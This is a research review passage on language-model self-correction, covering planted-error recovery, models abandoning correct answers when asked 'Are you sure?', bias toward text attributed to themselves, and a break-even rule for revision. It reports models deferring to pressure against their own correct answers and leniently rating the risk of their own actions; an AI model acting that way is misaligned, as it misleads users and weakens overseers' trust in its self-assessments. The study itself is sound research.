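Planted errors may be easier to fix than a model's own. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats these rates as a lower limit on the share of their own errors that the models could have caught. Tsui did not compare them with the results of asking the question again, so some of the successes may just be lucky second attempts.

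Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models directly to check their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more solutions than it recognised as wrong. Li used separate prompts for the two tasks, and a model that solves a problem again can reach the right answer without identifying its mistake. The recognition rates are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

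Li also concludes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, corrected 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate (6% to 35%) includes the other two models' rates.

### Correct answers that waver under review

Models can also change correct answers to wrong ones when asked to reconsider. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell in all seven models.

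| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | about 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | about 37% |
| o1-mini | 78.3% | 74.1% | 15.6% | about 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | about 52% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 52.8% | 26.5% | about 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.4% | 50.1% | 58.2% | about 70% |
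| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | about 68% |

(The first and last columns of figures follow from the published accuracies, drops and shares of abandoned answers.)

Llama-3.1-8B changed about 59% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so whether an answer was right had little influence on whether it survived. GPT-4o distinguished better, changing wrong answers about two and a half times as often as right ones, and still lost accuracy. The reason is arithmetic:

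change in accuracy = share of first answers that are wrong × proportion of these corrected − share that are right × proportion of these abandoned

For GPT-4o, the change in accuracy is 0.159 × 0.29 − 0.841 × 0.113, a loss of about 5 percentage points. GPT-4o starts with more than five right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it would have to correct wrong answers at more than five times the rate at which it abandons right ones. The required ratio is higher for models that start out more accurate.

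When questioned repeatedly over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues also read intermediate answers from the internal states of Llama-3-8B and found that "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" had very similar effects. At least for this model, a neutral-sounding question may work much like a denial.

Putting the original question at the end of the follow-up message reduced how often GPT-4o abandoned a right answer, from 11.3% to 6.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 58.8% to 52.8%.

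The researchers also trained models on four to ten examples of keeping a correct answer. After this training, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B no longer abandoned any right answers. But the accuracies imply that Llama-3.1-8B now corrected only about 2% of its wrong answers, down from 68%, so it had mostly learned to keep its first answer. GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers.

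Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added DeepSeek to the models in the version published at the conference ACL, and kept the same general conclusion.

### What has changed since 2023

Jie Huang and colleagues challenged early optimism about self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They argued that models asked to review all their answers, without being told which were wrong, may introduce more errors than they fix.

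One objection, made in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), is that telling a model to "find problems" encourages it to change its answer. With neutral wording and a temperature of 0, every model in that study improved. Zhang and colleagues also used a temperature of 0 and a prompt they considered fair, yet accuracy fell, so researchers do not agree on which wording is neutral. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) goes further than either by telling the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one.

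Later work distinguishes noticing an error from correcting it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on a multiple-choice task, but their accuracy hardly changed. Many revisions evidently replaced one wrong answer with another. Even when revision was guided by knowledge of which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by only about 3 to 6 points in four of the models.

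A model can also reject its own correct answer and then repeat it when asked to revise. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a set-up in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises it. When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 18 correct ones, or 35% of all the correct answers. In 15 of these cases the revision repeated the original answer, and in the other three it was wrong. The final accuracy understated the harm done by the reviews. A reviewer from another model family found fewer errors, but 43% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 15% for self-review.

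Recent models can improve their answers by reviewing them, but not reliably. *SIRIS* (2026) tested 13 models on whether a recommendation still held when the simulator behind it contained errors. A review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and introduce 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. The general claim that models cannot correct themselves is out of date, but errors introduced during review, which worried researchers in 2023, still offset some of the gains.

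### Accepting a verified fix

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no clear sign that models resist corrections to their own work, as they should if they defended it. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They kept drafts that failed a requirement and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix the failure without breaking another requirement.

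The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with its draft in its own earlier turn. A different model judged the same edit in a new conversation, where the prompt presented the text neutrally as a draft response. Neither model knew that a program had verified the fix. The measure is a difference in rejection rates:

rejection gap = author's rejection rate − other model's rejection rate

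In the main test, authors rejected 15.3% of good fixes and the other models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). A positive gap would mean that authors reject good fixes more often than the other models do.

| Author of the draft | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Author rejects | Other model rejects | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +4.9 | −4.9 to +14.7 | 13.7% | 8.8% | 34 |
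| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.8 | −17.5 to +19.3 | 17.5% | 15.8% | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −14.0 | −29.8 to 0.0 | 15.8% | 29.8% | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −28.2 | −53.8 to −7.7 | 15.4% | 43.6% | 13 |

Models reject their own drafts at nearly the same rate, while the rejection rates of the other models range from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault point out that the gaps for individual models mainly reflect how strict the comparison models were. This also weakens the null result, because strict comparison models could hide a real reluctance among models to reject their own drafts. Having the same model judge its draft in a new conversation would avoid this problem. The sample is also small, and the researchers do not rule out effects below about 13 points.

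The first pilot used a written label instead of real authorship. Two models accepted 44.3% of the good fixes when the drafts were described as their own and 43.5% when the same drafts were described as another AI model's. The rejection rate was therefore 0.7 points lower for drafts labeled as their own, give or take about 9.5 points. The pilot had only 11 drafts, and the models had not written them in that conversation. It also offered several nearly identical fixes for each draft, and in about half of the rejections the models called the fix redundant. A second pilot used real authorship and offered one fix per draft. Authors and other models both accepted 84.0% of the fixes (27 drafts, with an interval of 13.6 points either way).

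When authors rejected a good fix in the main test, 38 of their 39 stated reasons were criticisms of the edit, such as that it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The other was a preference for the original. Another language model classified these reasons, and they may not be what caused the rejections.

### How the results fit together

These experiments give the model different jobs.

| Experiment | First text | What the prompt asks for | Who supplies the correction? |
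|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui, error in the model's turn | Wrong, planted | Nothing beyond the original question | The model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Right or wrong, the model's own | A second answer, with a hint of doubt | The model |
| Guey and Bougault | Wrong, the model's own | A decision on one edit | The experimenters |

Llama-3.1-8B was tested in the first two experiments. It corrected almost none of the GSM8K-SC errors planted in its own turn, yet it abandoned most of its correct yes-or-no answers when asked whether it was sure. A general tendency to trust or distrust its own text can't explain both results. A simpler reading is that the model rarely reconsiders an answer unprompted but readily changes it when a prompt invites a change. This remains a conjecture because the two experiments used different questions, but the effect of "Wait" is consistent with it.

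The prompt's wording may also explain why these results seem to conflict with the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found. In their experiment, GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer after receiving neutral advice, which contained no opinion. The first answer was also visible in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but GPT-4o changed far more of its answers when asked whether it was sure, a question that cast doubt on the answer.

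Guey and Bougault supplied the fix, which removed the hardest part of correcting an answer. A model can overlook a missing word in its draft and still recognise that an edit adds it. The requirements are also clear enough to leave little room for favouritism, whereas models are more lenient when they rate the quality and risk of their own actions. A model might rate a flawed draft too highly and still accept a good edit, because accepting it does not require the model to call the draft bad.

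## What could explain these effects?

Much of the evidence fits the hypothesis that a model gives a text more weight when it attributes the text to itself. The model would then be less likely to change an answer that the text supports, and more likely to change one that the text opposes. This is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested both predictions on the same models.

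The hypothesis fits the lenient ratings that Khullar and colleagues found. It also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was more likely to keep a visible answer when the prompt called it the model's own. In *Who Flips?*, models were more likely to give up an answer when a note called the opposing argument their own. In both cases, the models favoured the text attributed to them.

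Suppose each such text adds a fixed amount *w* to the option it supports. In *Who Flips?*, the model's visible first answer adds *w* to the right option. An anonymous argument can persuade only through its content, but the note also adds *w* to the wrong option, which cancels the *w* from the first answer. Models that hold firmly to their visible answers should therefore respond strongly to the note. GPT-4o fits this prediction. It almost never changed a visible answer after neutral advice, and in Wang and Koch's experiment it adopted the opposing position in 91% of trials when told that position was its own. But one model is weak support, and the studies by Kumaran and colleagues and Nikeghbal and colleagues share no models.

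Several results don't fit. The note raised Gemma-4-26B's flip rate by less than a percentage point, although most of its answers could still have flipped. No wording of Wang and Koch's label had much effect on GPT-5.4. Guey and Bougault found no sign that models reject good fixes to their own drafts more often than other models do. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave up many of their own correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?" Telling a model that it had written an insecure patch barely changed its ratings.

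The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a model's own text should carry more weight. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

### The note as evidence

A model may treat the note in *Who Flips?* as information about how reliable the argument is. The updating rule that Kumaran and colleagues used shows how much difference this could make. Let *c* be the model's own accuracy and *a* the accuracy of the source that contradicts it. If the two make their mistakes independently, then:

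odds of the first answer against the other option = *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*)/*a*

A model that answers 80% of two-option questions correctly starts with odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, in favour of its answer. If it assumes that an anonymous source is right half the time, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If it reads in a note that it is the source, *a* is also 0.8, so the second factor is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and the odds fall to 1 to 1.

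The two options are tied whenever the source and the model are equally reliable, at any level of reliability. Their answers don't have to be independent either, since two conflicting answers from one source under the same conditions are equally likely to be correct. With four options, as in MMLU, the two disputed options are still tied if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. At an accuracy of 0.8, each disputed option would have about a 46% chance of being correct, and each of the other two about 4%.

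When a model rates two answers as equally likely, even a weak argument is enough to decide between them. Some of the extra flips may therefore be a reasonable response to a misleading note. An argument that the model was told to write is no evidence about the answer and shouldn't change the odds.

The experiments with expert labels show that models respond to descriptions of how reliable a source is, but don't weigh this information well. Most of the proprietary models that Tang and Lin tested would have to change wrong answers roughly 5 to 9 times as often as right ones to gain accuracy by revising their answers. When an expert source disagreed with them, they did so only 1.1 to 2.9 times as often. Calling the source an expert lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 4.8 points, even when the arguments were identical.

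Gemma 3 12B gave extra weight to a visible answer only when the prompt presented it as the model's own. This is hard to explain if the model was weighing sources as evidence, because it would then have given extra weight to answers from other sources instead.

The other difficulty is that the note's effect shrinks as the Qwen models get larger. The larger ones are probably more accurate, and the note should affect a more accurate model more, because it starts further from a tie (at odds of 9 to 1 if its accuracy is 0.9). Larger models may give the note less weight, but this is speculation.

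If the note works as evidence, its effect should depend on how confident the model was in its first answer. If the model was 95% confident, contradiction from a source that is right 80% of the time still leaves odds of 4.75 to 1 in favor of the first answer, so the note should rarely overturn it. The extra flips should occur mostly among less confident answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues found more flips where the first answer contained more hedging, but they did not report whether the note's own effect was larger there.

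### Commitment, or a stand-in for lost reasons

People also tend to stand by choices they have made. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants first made a two-way judgement about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. The first judgement strongly biased the estimates. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop keeping track of the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps their behaviour consistent. Another is that they use the choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind it, inferring that they must have had good reason to make it.

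Either explanation could apply to a language model. In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 12B's first reply contained only a letter, so the transcript didn't show how confident the model had been or why. The model could have used the letter as a substitute for this missing information. Khullar and colleagues favour commitment as the explanation for lenient ratings, and compare it to the way people invest more in a failing project because they started it.

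The invented cities partly test the stand-in explanation. All 400 latitudes were in the prompt, so the model had less need to infer the evidence from its earlier answer, yet it still kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. However, it answered only 76.0% of these questions correctly, so finding the right entry was evidently not easy, and an earlier answer could still have been a useful shortcut.

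Kumaran and colleagues fitted a regression to four-option factual questions, using confidence in the first answer, the advice and whether the answer was visible. The regression also predicted Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on school mathematics. This suggests that the effect of a visible answer is not limited to questions about latitude, but it doesn't show whether commitment or a stand-in for it causes the effect.

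Commitment alone would make a model resist the argument in *Who Flips?*, with or without the note. It can explain the extra flips only if the note creates a second, conflicting commitment to an answer the model cannot remember giving. The code ratings are also a problem for this explanation. If putting a patch in the model's turn were enough to commit the model to it, other models' patches in that turn should get the same boost, and they usually don't.

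Telling a model that its earlier answer was picked at random would help separate the two explanations. If the model had been treating the answer as a sign of good reasons, the answer should no longer influence it. A model that sticks to an answer only for consistency might still defend it.

### Recognising familiar text

A model may be able to tell from the text itself that a patch is its own. Its own writing has low perplexity, meaning that the text is unsurprising to the model, because it consists of tokens the model considered likely. The model could prefer such text without identifying the author. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it (discussed in Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*). Alternatively, the model could first recognise the text as its own and then treat it differently.

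Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for self-recognition in the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when many are plausible. They showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Each answer appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn or without chat formatting. Entropy was lowest for the model's own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. The base model, which has had no chat training, showed almost no gap.

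Llama's answers might be easier for any model to predict, so the researchers repeated the test with every pairing of five models. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

Part of the cause seems to be a response to surprise. The researchers added single tokens to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed:

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *α* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

*H* is the entropy before the added token, Δ*H* is the change after it, and *S* is how surprising the token was. A token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity *α* was similar with and without chat formatting. *β*, the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected, was strongly negative only with chat formatting. Shifting the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, so the link is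 causal.

This resembles the pattern in the code ratings, where both real authorship and position mattered. But entropy and ratings measure different things. Llama-3.1-70B's own text lowered its entropy even in a user turn, whereas code ratings in a new context were much the same whoever wrote the patch. Familiarity alone therefore cannot explain the leniency.

Planted text often gets no boost, possibly because models detect that they didn't write it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models can distinguish inserted assistant messages from their own better than chance, sometimes from superficial cues such as style or formatting. A model that detects another author's patch may not treat it as its own, even when the patch appears in the model's own turn.

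Familiarity with the text cannot explain the effect of the note in *Who Flips?*, because the argument is identical with and without the note. A model's own unlabelled arguments were also not generally more persuasive to it than other models' arguments. GPT-5.1 gave up more answers after its own ten-sentence arguments (21.3%) than after other models' (15.5%), but this may just be because it writes better arguments. When Nikeghbal and colleagues chose the most effective argument for each question from all seven models, 24.4% of the chosen arguments came from GPT-5.1 and only 3.7% from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B gave up its answers slightly more often after other models' arguments than after its own.

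The effects also change in opposite directions as model size increases. The entropy gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, while the note had its greatest effect on the smallest Qwen model. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

To test whether familiarity affects a model's ratings, researchers could rewrite the model's patch in another style without changing what the code does. If familiarity matters, the rewritten patch should lose some of its ratings boost, and another model's patch with equally low perplexity should get a boost too.

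### What training leaves out and what it rewards

Tsui attributes the self-correction blind spot to a shortage of corrected mistakes in training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training datasets. The typical example in ordinary chat datasets contained none, while the medians in two large datasets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference in corrections, because reasoning traces are longer and the list includes common words such as "But" and "No".

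A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its average blind-spot rate fell by 76%. On the school mathematics problems, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correction. However, part of the drop in the blind-spot rate occurred because the model recovered from fewer errors in the user's message (55.6%, down from 65.2%). The experiment also shows only that suitable examples can reduce the blind spot, not that their absence caused it.

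A shortage of such examples doesn't easily explain lenient ratings. Most models with reasoning training in Tsui's benchmark had little or no blind spot, but Khullar and colleagues found lenient ratings in reasoning models too. Khullar and colleagues also explicitly asked for an assessment, so their models didn't have to start reviewing on their own.

Training may also reward deference. Developers often train models on human judgements of which response is better, and people may prefer responses that agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues conjecture that this could cause the overreaction to opposing advice, but they did not compare models with and without such training. Deference would explain why a model yields to a user's objection. It is less clear why the model would yield more when the user says that the objection was originally the model's own, unless it treats this as a stronger objection.

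Running the *Who Flips?* experiment on the same model at successive stages of training would help test the deference explanation. Asvin G. and Lindsey did something similar for entropy, using published versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. The base model showed no difference in entropy between its own text and other models'. Training on example responses lowered the entropy of its own text, relative to other models', only in the assistant turn. Training on preferred and rejected responses extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers widened it further. If deference produces the extra flips, the note's effect should grow mainly when preference training begins. If the note's effect appears earlier, preference training can't be its only cause.

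### Does any extra sentence change the answer?

Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the note might work just because it adds a sentence. It begins with "Note:", which may draw attention to the argument. Wang and Koch's results support this for GPT-4o, which adopted the planted position much more often when the label included the words "Note that".

Disruption is the weakest of the five as a general explanation. A merely disruptive sentence should sometimes raise the flip rate and sometimes lower it, but the note raised it in all seven models. The content of the sentence also clearly matters. Tang and Lin found that a neutral sentence about a separate session had almost no effect on average, while other descriptions of the source lowered the flip rate.

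The remaining possibility is that the note's form and content both contribute. If an otherwise identical note with no named author raised the flip rate as much, authorship would be irrelevant.

### Why a written label moves answers but hardly moves ratings

*Who Flips?* reports that adding one sentence raised flip rates by 7.1 points on average. By contrast, Khullar and colleagues found that stating who had written a patch typically changed a model's average rating by no more than half a point out of ten.

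Part of the difference may come from the measures. A flip is all or nothing, so a small effect can change the result when a model is close to switching. Suppose a model internally scores each opposing argument from 0 to 10 and changes its answer when the score passes 5. A label that adds half a point to every score will flip the answers whose arguments scored between 4.5 and 5. That is 5% of answers if the scores are spread evenly over the scale, and more if they cluster around 5. The same half-point increase could therefore look negligible in an average rating and substantial in a flip rate. Gemma 3 12B's steep switching thresholds make this plausible.

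The label is also more relevant to one question than the other. "This reasoning was produced by you" suggests that the model once reached a different answer, which matters for deciding which answer is right. "You wrote this patch" is little evidence of whether a database query is open to attack, and the model can check the code itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, written labels shifted scores for story elements, where there is no such fact to check, by a small but consistent amount.

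In *Who Flips?*, the label also affects the model's choice between its first answer and an opposing argument. The first answer has an advantage because it is already in the model's own turn, and labeling the opposing argument as the model's own removes that advantage. Reviewing a patch doesn't involve choosing between two texts in this way.

The studies also used different models and tasks, so none of these reasons is established. A direct test would show the same model a counter-argument with and without the note, asking it to rate the argument in one session and give its final answer in another. If the studies' results differ because of what they measured, adding the note should barely change the average rating but raise the flip rate, and the extra flips should come from arguments rated near the middle of the scale.

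### Evidence from inside the models

No published study of models' internal workings appears to isolate the cause of either the extra flips or the lenient ratings. However, researchers have found internal signals related to authorship and shown that changing them affects what models do. They usually change these signals by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a text.

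Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the user's message and when the same error was in the model's own turn. The average difference gave a direction that encodes the conversational role. Steering the models towards the user side of this direction made them correct more of the errors in their own turn, while a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. A direction computed from school mathematics problems also worked on other tasks. When the steering was very strong, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes opened a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if replying to a user.

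This is the best causal evidence for any of the effects, but it concerns unprompted correction. Tsui attributes the result to conversational role, not authorship, because the error's role and its position in the conversation always changed together. Adding "Wait" greatly improved correction but hardly moved the models along this direction, so there must be at least one other way to improve correction. Petrova and Vejsiu's theory that the blind spot comes from how errors propagate through attention doesn't settle the matter, because their paper contains inconsistencies.

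Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a direction that could make the model claim or deny having written a text, whoever the real author was. This worked every time at the best settings. However, according to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), the model did not consistently beat simple rules based on perplexity at recognising its own text.

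A claim of authorship may depend little on the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), the probability that a model claimed authorship was about 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human-written ones. Strong steering raised both probabilities to about 0.99 or lowered both to about 0.05. The effect came from changing the model's activity outside the summary, not while it was reading the summary.

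Recognition may also involve more than one mechanism. Asvin G. and Lindsey used a system prompt to tell Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When they asked it to "think of a food" and began its answer with "Haggis is", the model correctly reported the prefill. They then replaced its stored internal record of the request with the record from a prompt that asked about haggis. Across five such topics, the model's probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to at most 0.16. The replacement had this effect even when it was made after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the request with the answer only when it has to report whether there was a prefill. This comparison did not depend on the representations of surprise and entropy they had identified.

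If this separation is general, a written label and a patch in the model's own turn could affect behaviour through different mechanisms. That would be another reason why they affect ratings unequally, but the researchers did not test ratings or counter-arguments.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that could connect these findings to behaviour. When the researchers inserted an unlikely word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model usually said it had not intended the word. If they had first added a representation of the word to the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. The same technique might make a model accept an inserted answer as its own. Researchers could then challenge the answer and test whether the model defends it more firmly than an inserted answer it disowns. The model would have generated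 neither answer, so any difference would have to come from accepting the answer as its own or from the intervention itself. Adding a representation of an unrelated concept instead would show how much the intervention contributes.

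## How should consistency be measured when authorship changes the result?

Most of these explanations make predictions about flip rates, but a single flip rate isn't enough to test them. A model that changes its answer after reading a labelled counter-argument may be responding to the label, to the argument, to the fact that someone disagrees, or to being asked again. Measuring the effect of authorship requires separating these four influences and testing what happens when the first answer is wrong.

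### Four quantities in one flip rate

The separation takes four follow-up prompts to the same question. The first only asks it again, the second adds an opposing answer, the third adds an argument for that answer, and the fourth adds a sentence naming the argument's source. Suppose a model abandons 4%, 12%, 30% and 37% of its correct answers under these prompts. Subtracting each rate from the next gives the four parts:

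- **Being asked again:** 4 points.
- **Disagreement:** 12 − 4 = 8 points.
- **The argument:** 30 − 12 = 18 points.
- **The label:** 37 − 30 = 7 points.

The model abandons 37% of its correct answers after the labelled argument, but the label accounts for only 7 of those percentage points. *Who Flips?* measured the third and fourth rates, so the self-attribution delta is the fourth minus the third, and the unlabelled flip rate combines the other three parts.

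The same subtraction works for Tang and Lin's tests of disagreement without an argument. Among initially correct answers, disagreement added 7.2 points to GPT-4o mini's flip rate, and the expert label added another 6.9. For Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement added 16.3 points and the expert label added only 1.3.

In another set of prompts, adding an argument to the expert's answer raised the flip rate by 12.7 to 35.6 points in five models but had no significant effect in four newer ones. The amount of filler also changed, so these figures are approximate.

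The size of each part can depend on what the prompt already contains. For GPT-5.6-terra, the expert label added 6.8 points to an answer given alone but 2.0 points to an answer with an argument. A test of self-labels on counter-arguments should therefore measure the label's effect with the argument present.

### A second look without a challenge

Much of the flipping between answers can come from simply being asked again. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first independently and then a second time. In the full debate, each model saw the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning before judging again. In a control, it saw nothing from the others and was only asked to take a second careful look.

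For the 280 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every condition, the models all agreed on 43.2% at first, 83.6% after the second look and about 94% after the debate. The second look alone produced 79.6% of the debate's rise in agreement.

The models changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in every condition, including one that showed them random verdicts from invented peers. The displayed verdicts affected the direction of the changes. In the random condition, 89.5% of the changes went towards the verdict that most of the invented peers gave. Subtracting the second-look rate from the debate rate would miss this influence, because the two rates are almost equal. Researchers therefore need to record which answer a model switches to as well as how often it switches.

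The second-look prompt asked for more care instead of repeating the question exactly, and that request may suggest that the first answer was wrong. A fuller test would include both an exact repeat and a neutral request to reconsider.

Qu and colleagues used a different baseline, in which six simulated peers all said they were unsure. Models still changed 25.3% of their answers, compared with 34.9% when the peers split evenly between right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed more answers when the peers were unsure (44.0%) than when they were split (39.4%). Without the unsure baseline, a reader would have attributed every change in the split condition to the peers' answers.

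Unreadable replies can also distort the result. Shu lost 277 of the 600 pieces of code after one round of debate because at least one model gave an unreadable verdict. The models had initially split four to three on 31.1% of the lost cases but only 3.7% of the remaining ones. Most of the losses involved one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6. Leaving out unreadable replies can therefore remove many of the hardest cases, so a benchmark should report those replies separately.

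### Stability and stubbornness

A low flip rate can reflect stubbornness rather than reliability, as two of the models that Qu and colleagues tested show. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5%, so Gemma looks far more reliable by this measure.

When all six peers gave the right answer, Gemma corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers, barely more than the 3.2% it corrected when the peers were split. Qwen corrected 98.2% when all six were right. Gemma mostly kept its answer and Qwen mostly followed the group, whether or not the group was right.

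Qwen3.5-35B was the steadiest model in *Who Flips?*, but it might also resist correction when it is wrong. Testing this requires also measuring the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after a sound argument.

### The break-even rule

The two rates also show whether revision raises or lowers accuracy. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that the model reverses and *b* the share of wrong answers that it reverses. On a two-option question, reversing a wrong answer always corrects it, so:

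change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

This is positive only if:

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

At an initial accuracy of 90%, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, so the model must reverse wrong answers more than nine times as often as correct ones for accuracy to rise. Suppose it reverses 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, it corrects 2 of the 10 wrong ones and reverses 4.5 of the 90 correct ones. Accuracy falls by 2.5 points, even though the model is four times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one.

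*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to any task with a clear test of success, such as whether a program passes its tests. With more than two possible answers, *b* must count only the wrong answers that become right. The required ratio rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%, where a model that abandons more than about 5.3% of its correct answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every mistake. *Who Flips?* found no unlabelled flip rate below 17.5%, though its challenges were stronger than most users' would be.

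Total accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich illustrates this with self-correction results published by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183. The model could have corrected none of its nine mistakes and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or corrected all nine and changed 17. Calculating the rates requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

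Even that record can mislead if the scoring program couldn't read the first answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore separates changes in content from changes in format, since a model may appear to correct an answer when it has only put it in the required format.

### How models measure up

Tang and Lin compared nine models with this rule, using disagreement from an expert source that gave no argument.

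| Model | Initial accuracy | Ratio needed | Ratio measured | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 6.7 | 1.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 5.8 | 1.1 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 8.7 | 2.2 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 4.9 | 4.0 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 7.1 | 5.8 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 8.3 | 1.8 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 2.3 | −4.8 |
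| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 8.8 | 2.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 8.3 | 11.0 | +0.4 |

(The ratios needed follow from the accuracies. The last four models answered up to 250 questions with different prompts, and the others up to 1,989.)

Only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its required ratio. It changed just seven answers, four from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, so this is hardly evidence that revision helped.

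A label's effect on the flip rate also does not reliably predict its effect on accuracy. The expert label raised the flip rate by about 5 points in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama's accuracy fell by 3.8 points, while Mistral's fell by 0.9 points, which was within the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer answers with the label, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

How much a self-label lowers accuracy also depends on its effect on wrong answers, which has not been measured. If the label makes a model with 90% accuracy abandon another 7% of its correct answers, the model must also correct another 63% of its wrong ones to be as accurate as it was without the label.

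These calculations assume that every answer gets challenged. Suppose users challenge half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its correct ones. At 90% accuracy, they challenge 5 wrong answers and 9 correct ones out of every 100, so the required ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. The model in the earlier example, which reverses 20% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, would gain about half a point instead of losing 2.5. *The Calibration Floor* includes such differences in its formula for systems that revise only low-confidence answers. A developer applying the rule should use the accuracy of the answers that users challenge.

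### Varying authorship, position, label and correctness separately

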